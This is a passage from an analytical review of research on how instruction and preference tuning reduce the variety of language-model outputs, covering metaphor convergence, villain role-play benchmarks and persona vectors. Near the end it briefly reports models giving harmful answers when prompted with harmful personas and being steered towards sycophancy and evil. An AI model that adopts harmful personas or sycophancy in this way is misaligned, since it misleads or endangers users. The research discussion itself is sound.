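Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing from the model's own probabilities instead of comparing finished answers. Their branching factor is the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step:

branching factor = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers, and N is the number of tokens in an answer. If a model always chose between two equally likely tokens, the branching factor would be 2. If the two tokens instead had probabilities of 70% and 30% at every step, it would be 1.84, calculated in the same way as the Vendi score for the river and thief metaphors.

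Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt, with both base and tuned models at a temperature of 1.0. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2.

The branching factor tends to fall as a text gets longer, because each new token gives the model more context. To check that tuning wasn't the cause, the researchers replaced the opening of a model's text with random tokens. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped and then began to fall again. Tuning lowers the branching factor throughout the text and makes its early decline steeper, so a fair comparison has to use the same position in the text.

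On a story-writing task, the stage responsible for most of the loss differed between two sizes of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3:

| Model | Drop at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, support the 7B result with a very different measure. They showed a separate base model nine answers to a prompt and measured how well it could then predict a tenth. The score is high if the tenth is still hard to predict, with a penalty for incoherent text. On 150 general prompts, the average score fell from 0.481 for the OLMo-2 7B base model to 0.329 after SFT, which again accounts for most of the drop, then to 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning.

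Nobody has repeated this check on the 13B model, and two models are too few to show that size determines which stage matters most. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to both scale and training recipe. In a set of models they measured from another project, RLHFlow, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 at SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest answers preserved more of the range. Together with the Olmo 3 results, these results make it unlikely that any one stage is always the main cause.

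Small differences in branching factor compound over a long answer. The drop from 2.35 to 2.17 reduces the effective number of 100-token continuations by a factor of nearly 3,000. But most of those continuations may be rewordings of each other. The branching factor counts a choice between two adjectives the same as a choice between two plots, so it can't show how many voices or ideas a model has lost. It also doesn't show whether tuning creates the narrow paths or just selects ones already latent in the base model.

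### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the largest gap. Liu asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and drew ten answers per question from each model at temperature 1.0. The base model's answers fell into an average of 9.26 clusters per question, and the tuned model's into 3.58. The tuned model's ten answers all fell into one cluster for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the base model.

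These clusters depend on spelling rather than meaning. Liu's program lists every pair of adjacent characters in each answer, then divides the number of pairs that two answers share by the number found in either answer. Two answers join the same cluster if the result is at least 0.4. "No harm" and "no danger" share 2 of 12 pairs, so they score 0.17 and count as different. "It is safe" and "it is not safe" share 9 of 12, so they score 0.75 and count as the same.

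This kind of clustering can inflate the gap between base and tuned models. A base model that phrases one idea in ten ways, or drifts off the subject, gets nearly the maximum score. A tuned model often opens with a standard phrase or restates the question, so its answers overlap even when the rest of the text differs. Liu limited answers to 40 tokens, which gave these openings a lot of weight.

In a follow-up experiment on 50 questions, the tuned model's average rose from 3.02 clusters with a 40-token limit to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Since ten answers can form at most ten clusters, a base model could exceed the last figure by no more than 1.7. The count also depends on the clustering method. Classifiers that tested whether answers imply one another found between 4.7 and 5.4 clusters in the tuned model's 40-token answers, rather than 3.58.

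Not all meaning-based measures make the tuned model look more varied, though. Liu found that the answers formed a single cluster for 79% of the full set of 790 questions when grouped by embeddings, compared with 40% when grouped by character pairs. For 322 questions, the answers differed in wording but formed one cluster by meaning. The embedding results depend on a similarity threshold of 0.85, and answers on the same topic tend to have similar embeddings even when their content differs. The experiments support a loss of variety in Qwen3-14B, but not the claim that tuning generally cuts the number of distinct answers by a factor of 2.6.

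Other models lost much less by the same character-based measure. Liu followed two sets of models through their training:

| Models | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tulu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Liu identifies DPO as the main cause of collapse because the share of questions with only one cluster rose most at that stage in Zephyr. But SFT and DPO removed almost the same number of clusters in that model, 0.65 and 0.62. In Tulu 3, the last stage combined DPO with reinforcement learning and restored most of what SFT had removed. The training recipe seems to matter more than whether developers used DPO.

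### Randomness and imitation

Some tasks require varied answers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models to choose random numbers and to play games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which a predictable player loses. Tuned models chose 7 too often and became almost fully predictable in some game positions. Their creative writing tended towards pleasantness rather than originality.

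The number task avoids the main difficulty with stories. Every number in the range is a valid answer, so removing bad answers can't explain the result. A fair random choice also has a known distribution, so the result is a clear failure of what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional alignment. It is weaker evidence about what a model can express, since a model that always picks 7 may still write convincingly in many voices.

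West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on the paper's tasks. This fits a tradeoff between capability and unpredictability, but the models differed in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

The strongest version of the flattening claim is that models cannot produce a particular register on request. None of the evidence above tests this, but Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested something close to it in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts, ranging from journalism and academic prose to humour, mysteries and romance, and compared the models' continuations with the original ones.

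Milička and colleagues compared styles on six dimensions that the linguist Douglas Biber derived from how 67 grammatical features tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved, conversational writing to dense informational writing, and another from narrative to non-narrative. They then compared each model's average shift with the differences that normally appear between two halves of the same human text.

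The base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was the best imitator in English. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between two halves of a human text. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well. The tuned version of the same Llama model failed completely on some texts. On two of the dimensions, its continuations of quite different originals had nearly the same scores, as we would expect if it were flattening them into one register.

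The loss varied by genre. In a comparison of the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the version that continues text, fiction shifted most on the conversational and narrative dimensions, while journalism and academic prose barely changed. This isn't a clean test of tuning, because the text-continuing version had also been through RLHF.

The task favours base models, which are trained to continue text. A tuned model might do better if a user described the style or asked for a revision. The base models' advantage also didn't carry over to Czech, for which the researchers found no fully functional base model. Claude 3 Opus, a tuned model, did best in Czech, but its shift was about as large as the worst ones in English. The study is good evidence that some tuned models imitate English registers less faithfully than base models do, but not that they can write in only one register.

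### Temperature, prompts and safety data

Karouzos and colleagues ran the base and tuned models at the same temperature, 0.6, which probably made the measured loss of variety smaller. The base model's variety of meaning averaged 0.37 at its recommended settings and 0.32 at 0.6. The researchers didn't test how much variety the tuned models would regain at higher temperatures.

Liu's results suggest that some narrowing would remain at higher sampling temperatures. The tuned Qwen model answered each of 50 questions five times, and the share of questions for which all five answers fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. That is still far above the base model's 1.0%, although the base model gave ten answers per question, and five answers are more likely than ten to form a single cluster. In Milička and colleagues' experiment, temperature had no systematic effect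 on style.

The same temperature can also affect two models' quality very differently. Yang and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 1.0 on science and mathematics questions and stopped excluding the least likely tokens. The base version of Llama 3 70B lost 19% of its accuracy, while the tuned version lost 3%. A stronger design would run each model at many temperatures and compare the variety of their outputs where quality is equal.

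Prompting is harder to match between base and tuned models. Khoriaty and colleagues gave their base model the bare prompt but put the tuned models' prompts in a chat format. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the text to continue, but told tuned models to match its style and write at least five thousand words. Karouzos and colleagues don't describe how they prompted the base model. If a base model receives a story premise with no sign that a story should follow, it may write more premises or discuss the one it was given. These responses would count as variety, although a user who wanted a story would consider them failures.

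The chat format may also narrow the tuned model's answers. *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025), cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that chat templates themselves reduce diversity. In another study, Milička and colleagues replaced a short instruction with ChatGPT's long standard one, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's style became closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction. So some of the difference between base and tuned models could come from their prompts rather than their training.

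Even with matched prompts and temperature, these comparisons wouldn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in their whole training recipe. The RL-Zero models don't isolate it either, because they skipped all of SFT and DPO, not just the safety examples.

Results across tasks give some reason to doubt that safety training is the main cause of the lost variety. Think kept 22% of the base model's variety on PRISM's contested questions, where caution might well make answers more alike, and 20% on one set of news summaries, where there is little to refuse. Liu also reports few refusals on TruthfulQA, so a stock refusal repeated ten times can't explain most of the single-cluster questions. This evidence is indirect because none of these studies ran the same tuning with and without the safety examples.

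## Whether tuning creates the narrowing or exposes it

If a finished assistant nearly always compares time to a river, it may have learned the habit during tuning. Or the base model may already have tended to make this comparison, and tuning only made the tendency visible by teaching the model to answer requests. Comparing checkpoints from before and after tuning can't easily separate these explanations, because a base model often doesn't answer the request. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue for the second explanation and tested it by controlling what the tuning data contained.

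### A river without examples of rivers

They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 950 general questions and answers from LIMA, a small dataset built to show that about a thousand examples can turn a base model into a usable assistant. They also included 30 requests for metaphors, with answers in the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 covered the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images they expected in metaphors on those topics. They then had the fine-tuned model generate 100 metaphors on each topic.

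The model still repeated certain images: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of the answers on its topic. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 lowered this to 28% but didn't change which image was most common on any topic. Since the training examples contained no metaphors for time, the tendency to use rivers probably came from the base model. But Claude wrote the 30 metaphors, so they could have passed on some of a tuned model's general tendencies.

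In the next experiment, the researchers added a single metaphor for each topic, with a request worded exactly like the test prompt. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. The researchers also tried implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. These never appeared in the model's answers, although it had trained on each one 14 times. It still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

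Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that SFT can amplify a favourite but can't introduce one is too strong. In their own follow-up, the model adopted the implausible metaphor for time after training on a set of about a thousand examples that included only five to seven copies of it.

A single copy may also have failed because the sandwich was too rare to begin with. In a version of the experiment that trained all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, one extra example raised the river's share from 57% to 90%, multiplying its odds by about 7. If the sandwich started at one in 10,000, the same multiplication would raise it to only 0.07%, and it would probably not appear in 100 answers. SFT could therefore multiply every image's odds by the same factor and still seem to work only on images the model already favoured.

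Stronger one-sided training can reverse a model's preference. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side became the default even when the model had leaned the other way, and under SFT this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. However, both sides were reasonable answers the models could already give, so reversing the preference is easier than teaching a model to make an unusual comparison, such as comparing time to a sandwich.

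### Base models that answer like assistants

If the favourites are already in the base model, the right prompt should reveal them without any tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave the Llama base model the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and it produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same opening. With this greeting, Llama produced a river 87% of the time. Olmo 3 7B produced a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3 8B did so 76% of the time.

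Adding a greeting involves no safety training, so this kind of narrowing can occur without it. But time is an extreme case. Across the three models and five topics, the favourite's median share was 34%, and for nostalgia in Qwen3 the favourite's share was only 16%.

The favourite also depends on the prompt. When the researchers showed Llama three well-known metaphors before asking for one about time, it chose a river in 82% of its answers and a thief in 17%. After three less conventional examples, the river's share fell to 27%, and most of the other answers were spread over 26 different images. Examples about nature shifted the answers on several topics towards seeds, mist and fog.

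The base model has no single hidden favourite for tuning to uncover. Given the assistant's greeting, the Llama base model shared the fine-tuned version's favourite on only two of the five topics, time and doubt. For language, it preferred a bridge to a map. Meta's tuned version of Llama sometimes differed from both. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model learns several associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

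Their experiments cover five topics, and they fine-tuned only one base model, on a dataset that is tiny by current standards. By comparison, Olmo 3's SFT sets each contain more than two million examples.

The base models may also have learned some of their habits from other tuned models. Olmo 3's base training included instruction data, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that similar data may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. If so, the narrowing could appear before a model's own tuning and still come from the tuning of earlier models. Repeating the greeting test on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would help separate these possibilities.

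Yang and colleagues found a similar effect without choosing a greeting by hand. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of each answer, but the tuned 8B version supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely next token had a low probability. Most of these "nudges" came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell rapidly. It fell more slowly on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They hypothesise that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with stylistic words such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model had already learned.

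The helper was a much smaller model, so greater ability probably doesn't explain the result. But the method intervenes where the base model has the most options, and any confident helper might reduce the variety there. Inserting random tokens had the opposite effect in the same researchers' earlier test, so foreign text alone isn't enough to reduce variety. A better control would use words from a tuned model that doesn't write like an assistant.

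### Testing beyond metaphors

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one item in each of 96 categories. The models often agreed. For example, 95% of the answers for a tree were "oak". Parikh then took about six of the most popular answers in each category and checked which one was most likely under several base models. The most popular answer ranked first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

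SFT didn't raise that percentage, but in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 it raised the top answer's average share of the probability among these candidates from 44% to 58%. This is good evidence that many favourites exist before tuning and that tuning strengthens them. Because Parikh read the probabilities directly, the result doesn't depend on whether the base model follows instructions.

The favourites usually aren't the most common words. The models' top answer matched the most frequent candidate in general text in only 14 of the 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models almost never gave it when asked for a vegetable.

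Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied 15 tasks such as choosing a random digit, each with 100 wordings. In the base models, the distribution of answers changed greatly with the wording, so one prompt might favour 7 and another 1. After SFT, the distributions were nearly the same for every wording and close to one that the base model had already produced for a particular wording. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the numbers that this distribution already favoured.

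With 100 base distributions to choose from, one is likely to resemble the distribution after SFT by chance. Still, the distributions after SFT were much closer to their matching base distributions than many of the other base distributions were. Samanta and colleagues couldn't find a matching base distribution for colour names or metaphors about time, so their evidence is strongest for tasks with a small, fixed set of answers.

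Parikh also found a possible counterexample. The 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never chose it in 199 answers. After SFT, it became the top answer, at 14% (27 of 198). It then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples.

Zero in 199 is compatible with a probability of up to about 1.5%, so SFT may have amplified a rare answer instead of creating a new one. Either way, it wasn't the base model's most common answer, so SFT can evidently change which answer is most common as well as how often the most common answer appears.

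### Several answers in one

Answers may also vary less from one to the next while each one covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions. The chat version's answers were more alike, with an average word overlap between two answers of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. They were also much longer, at 412 words instead of 37. The base model usually argued for either yes or no, while the chat version usually presented both sides.

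Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, they used GPT-4 to judge what the base model's answers contained that the chat version's left out. The base answers with the most material absent from the chat answers also tended to be the least helpful, so the researchers found little evidence that tuning had suppressed useful information.

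This could explain much of the lost variety in answers to factual questions or requests for advice. It explains less in creative writing, because a reader who gets a metaphor about a river doesn't also get the one about a thief. Short answers can also be similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions averaged only 98 words and had an overlap of 0.45. The study also used a temperature of 0.5 and no open model larger than 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 may have undervalued useful ideas in badly written answers.

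Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the chat version by showing it example answers and a summary of what the chat version had said. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat version's answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two answers from the chat version itself.

The experiment therefore shows that the base model can produce something close to the assistant's answers without any change to its parameters. But the summary supplied much of the content, and comparing the best of five attempts with an average favours the base model. The experiment does not show that the base model would often give such answers unprompted.

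### Base models and their training data

Some variety may already be missing before tuning starts. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) uses short openings from the training data of three model families and compares the original continuations with the models' own. It measures variety with a version of the Vendi score that removes the variety due to the openings. The table gives the effective number of continuations when the models sampled from their full probability distributions.

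| Model family | Training data | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | −12% |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | −8% |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | −8% |

The models were less varied than their training data in every case, and the gap grew when they always chose the most likely token. But the openings were only three to five tokens long and the continuations two to four, which is enough to compare common phrases but not plots, opinions or voices.

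Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, got a different result with longer texts. They had base models write up to 1,024 tokens and compared the entropy of that text with the models' log loss on human text, which measures how badly they predicted it on average. The models' entropy was higher than their log loss and rose as they wrote. Since log loss is at least as high as the entropy of the human text itself, the models' writing was less predictable than people's by this measure.

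Much of this extra entropy came from accumulating errors, so it doesn't mean that base models have more ideas than human writers. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and in the largest models it lowered it too much. Pythia appears in both studies, so the choice of model alone can't explain why they disagree. Whether a base model is already too narrow depends on the text's length and what researchers measure.

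### Latent favourites and the strength of tuning

Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on broader data restored some of the variety that SFT on two teachers' answers had removed from Olmo 3, although the datasets also differed in other ways. This suggests that tuning does more than expose the model's existing favourites, since the choice of tuning data shouldn't matter much if that were all it did.

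The training method matters too. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity because it neglects rare patterns in its data and makes the model forget some of what it already knew. When they changed the training objective to address both problems, the models kept more variety without losing quality.

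Training after the base stage can greatly change how varied a model's answers are. DeepSeek V3-0324 and the later V3.2 come from the same base model, but developers gave V3.2 further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Parikh asked each model for an answer eight times in each of 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7.

These results are compatible with latent favourites. Under the theory of typicality bias, tuning raises the base model's probabilities to a power. Suppose that a base model answering like an assistant chooses among four metaphors for time, and that tuning applies different powers:

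| Power | River | Thief | Weaver | Glacier | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (broadening) | 33% | 28% | 23% | 16% | 3.9 |
| 1 (no change) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 3 (narrowing) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 2.4 |

The river is the most common answer in every row, so the preference comes from the base model. But its share of the answers ranges from a third to nearly two thirds, depending on the tuning. Parikh also set the temperature to zero, so that each model gave only its most likely answer. This removed about two thirds of the difference in how unusual the two DeepSeek models' answers were. The main change in V3.2 was therefore that it gave its less likely answers more often.

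Tuning can also change the order of the answers, which the example leaves out. The two DeepSeek models had different top answers in 40 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" became Olmo 3.1's top answer only after SFT. I think the best reading of the evidence is that the base model makes some answers much easier to reach than others, while the tuning data and method influence which answer comes first and how strongly it dominates.

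Fortier and colleagues infer that more diverse tuning data might not directly solve the problem. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that one unusual example won't displace a strong favourite, because they didn't test a broad change in the data. Researchers could test such a change by tuning copies of one base model on datasets of equal size but with different numbers of sources, then comparing the copies' favourites and how often each appears.

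## Role-play tests and traits measured inside the model

If safety training limits the characters a model can play, it should most limit those who lie, threaten or exploit people. A model can play a kind nurse without writing anything that safety training discourages, but a convincing con artist has to deceive someone. Comparing how well a model plays good and bad characters is therefore a more specific test of safety training than measuring the variety of its ordinary answers.

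### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, ran this comparison with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four levels of morality. From most to least moral, the levels are paragons, such as Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*; flawed but good characters; egoists, who put their own interests first but aren't necessarily malicious; and villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon.

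Each model received a prompt describing it as an expert actor, along with the character's profile and the start of a scene, and continued the scene. A judge model then gave each inconsistency with the profile a penalty from 1 to 5. The final score is 5, minus half the total penalty and a tenth of the largest single penalty, plus 0.15 for every turn the character speaks.

Across 18 models and settings, role-play scores averaged 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three quarters of the fall comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. Yi and colleagues attribute the fall to safety training, but that should produce the largest drop at the villains, whose lines are the most likely to contain harmful material. Egoists may do nothing worse than put themselves first, so the pattern fits better with general training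 to be helpful and considerate, which goes well beyond safety examples.

The scoring formula might also contribute to the gap between paragons and villains. It adds a bonus for each turn, which is meant to offset the extra chances of error in a long part, but four more turns raise a score by as much as the whole gap. If the bonus is too large and paragons have more turns than villains, paragons would score higher for equally good acting.

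The results for individual traits are harder to interpret. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had the highest penalties, and Yi and colleagues argue that these conflict most directly with training for honesty and helpfulness. But cruelty conflicts with that training too, and cruel villains had a lower penalty (3.33) than loyal paragons (3.43). Loyal villains had a higher penalty than either (3.74).

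The average character has about six traits, so the penalty for one trait also reflects the others that tend to occur with it. Characters with similar traits can also get very different penalties. Kate from *East of Eden* and Lilith from *City of Glass* are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

Yi and colleagues also found that models often replace manipulation with open hostility. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insults him and he makes physical threats. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points, while Claude lost 16. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression. But manipulation is also harder to write, because the model has to keep track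 of what each character knows and is hiding. Testing good characters who have to deceive, such as a spy protecting a refugee, would help separate these explanations.

General chat ability didn't predict how well models played villains. The correlation between models' villain scores and their ratings on Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was only about 0.04. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on came 14th for villains and tied for first on Arena. All the models tested were strong, so the result doesn't show that a much weaker model could play villains equally well. Their Arena ratings were within 71 points of each other, which means users would prefer the highest-rated model to the lowest only about 60% of the time.

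The paper's claim that highly aligned models are affected most is weaker. It rests mainly on the Claude models' reputation for strong safety training, which the researchers didn't measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score dropped by 0.48 and Claude Opus 4.1's by 0.45 between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, close to the average drop of 0.43. Qwen3-Max (0.65) and Grok 4 (0.56) had the largest drops.

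### Before and after preference tuning

Villains might also be hard to play for reasons unrelated to morality. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tested two such reasons, how familiar a character is and how its profile is laid out. They wrote profiles with the same 28 fields for 211 characters, then rewrote every profile as ordinary prose. About half the characters came from well-known films, dramas and animations, and the rest were newly invented. GPT-4o rated roughly half of each group as immoral.

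Five open models played the characters in two tests. In PersonaGym, a character answers single questions, and in CoSER, three characters share a scene for 18 turns. On CoSER's 100-point scale, scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than scenes with mostly moral ones. Invented characters scored 1.7 to 4.5 points higher than familiar ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. The layout of the profile raised or lowered scores by at most 2.5 points.

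Immoral characters also scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower on PersonaGym, which uses a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence because one of PersonaGym's five criteria is the control of toxic language, so a model could lose points for playing an abusive character convincingly.

Jun and colleagues then reversed the morality of some profiles while keeping the characters' personal details. For the largest Qwen3 model they tested, making moral characters immoral lowered the CoSER score by 22.2 points, but making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. If only morality had changed, the two effects should be about equal, so the rewriting itself probably made the profiles worse. If the rewriting did equal damage in both directions, morality accounts for 12.8 points of the drop and the damage for 9.4. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives 10.8 and 9.1. Morality still has a large effect,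 but a smaller one than the 22.2-point drop suggests.

Their most useful experiment for the tuning claim compares two checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, before and after DPO:

| CoSER score | Moral, before | Moral, after | Immoral, before | Immoral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the profile | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Human-like behaviour | 10.8 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
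| Storyline quality | 32.5 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

DPO improved the storylines by about 13 points for both moral and immoral characters, but nearly halved the immoral characters' fidelity to their profiles. The average gap between the two groups grew from 4.3 points to 7.6. (The paper reports the first gap as 4.53, but its averages differ by 4.33.) A later stage of reinforcement learning raised the overall scores somewhat but didn't close the gap.

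This is good evidence that preference tuning can make a model worse at playing immoral characters. It doesn't show that the safety examples were responsible, since they were only a small part of the preference data for the related Olmo 3 Think model. Some of the gap existed before DPO and could have come from SFT, or from immoral profiles containing more conflict and manipulation, which Jun and colleagues acknowledge may be harder to write.

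### Ability, willingness and the judge's taste

A low score for villains could mean that the model can no longer play them, that it can play them but usually doesn't, or that the judge gives villains low scores even when they are played well.

Jun and colleagues' remedy provides evidence about ability. Field-Aware Contrastive Decoding changes how the program chooses tokens but leaves the model's parameters alone. At each step, the model computes its probabilities twice, once with the full character profile and once with a copy that leaves out the immoral parts. The program then exaggerates the difference:

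adjusted score = full + α × (full − cleaned)

The scores are logarithms of token probabilities, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose a character can either lie or tell the truth, and the model gives the lie a probability of 20% with the full profile and 5% with the cleaned one. The adjustment raises the lie's probability to 54%.

This method raised immoral characters' fidelity from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small. Moral characters gained 2.5 points in Qwen3-8B and lost 0.9 in Mistral Small. By contrast, prompting Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised immoral characters' average score by less than a point and lowered moral characters' by 1.5.

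The method didn't change the parameters, so the two models could already use the immoral parts of a profile but gave them too little weight. Ordinary prompting didn't correct this, so users would still find that they could steer the models over a narrower range. However, in Qwen3-8B, the gap in how human the characters seemed grew slightly with the method, from 6.0 to 6.9 points.

Further training can also make models better at playing villains. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained copies of Llama 3 8B on role-play data in which villains' dialogue made up 0% to 50% of the total. As this share rose, the models did better on tests of role knowledge and style but worse on multiple-choice safety questions about bias and offensive language. This suggests a tradeoff between role-play and safety in that model, although the experiment varied the amount of villain dialogue,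 not the amount of safety training.

Tang and colleagues also compared nine released models, but this comparison is much weaker evidence for a tradeoff. They converted each model's safety and role-play scores into two shares that always add up to one. A model with a higher safety share therefore has a lower role-play share, even if it scores best on both.

Outright refusal doesn't seem to explain most of the low scores. Claude's version of the queen and king contained plenty of hostility, which a model that refused to write bad behaviour would have avoided. *The Assistant Axis* tested three open models with prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful question. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when given the questions alone. They often took on harmful roles, then, but the test didn't measure how well they played them.

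Models may be able to play villains better without writing much unsafe text. Contrastive decoding raised the share of Qwen3-8B's lines for immoral characters that a safety classifier flagged from 0.3% to only 0.7%, so most of what the model had previously failed to write was apparently harmless fiction.

Bias in the judge is the hardest explanation to rule out. Jun and colleagues point out that a judge that rewarded niceness would have given the adjusted villains lower fidelity scores, but GPT-4o gave them higher ones. Their human evaluations showed the same trends. A constant bias against villains also couldn't easily explain why the gap grew after DPO, since the same judge scored both checkpoints, but it could still explain part of the gap that existed before DPO. Yi and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to this bias because they compare only finished models and have no earlier checkpoint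 to show whether the gap changed with training.

### Traits inside the model

Role-play tests examine only what a model writes. Researchers can also look for traits in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to do this. To find a vector for rudeness, for example, researchers prompt a model to answer rudely and then politely, average the activations for each set of answers, and subtract the polite average from the rude one. If the rude average were (3, 5) and the polite average were (2, 1), the vector would be (1, 4), though real vectors have thousands of entries.

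A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a trait. Researchers can measure how far an answer's activations lie along it, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations as the model writes. If steering with a rudeness vector makes the answers ruder, the direction influences behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it. In two small open models, steering with Anthropic's vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination had the expected effects.

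*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* extends the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100. The researchers classed a trait as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points from it. Traits that started below 70 were steerable if they gained at least 10 points and resistant if they barely changed. The researchers also classed a trait as resistant if they couldn't extract a usable vector for it.

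| Traits | Qwen3-8B: default | Steerable | Resistant | gpt-oss-20b: default | Steerable | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner (17) | 6 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| General personality (19) | 3 | 16 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Teaching children (8) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Working as an agent (9) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All (53) | 24 | 28 | 1 | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The resistant traits in gpt-oss-20b include evil, which the paper counts separately because the model refused to write the examples needed for a vector.

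The models' defaults include empathy, trustworthiness, patience with children and resourcefulness. Steering had the largest effects on more exaggerated or undesirable traits. It raised hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, impoliteness by 41 in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss-20b. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged which of the 17 therapist traits were desirable, and the models' defaults matched those judgments on 16.

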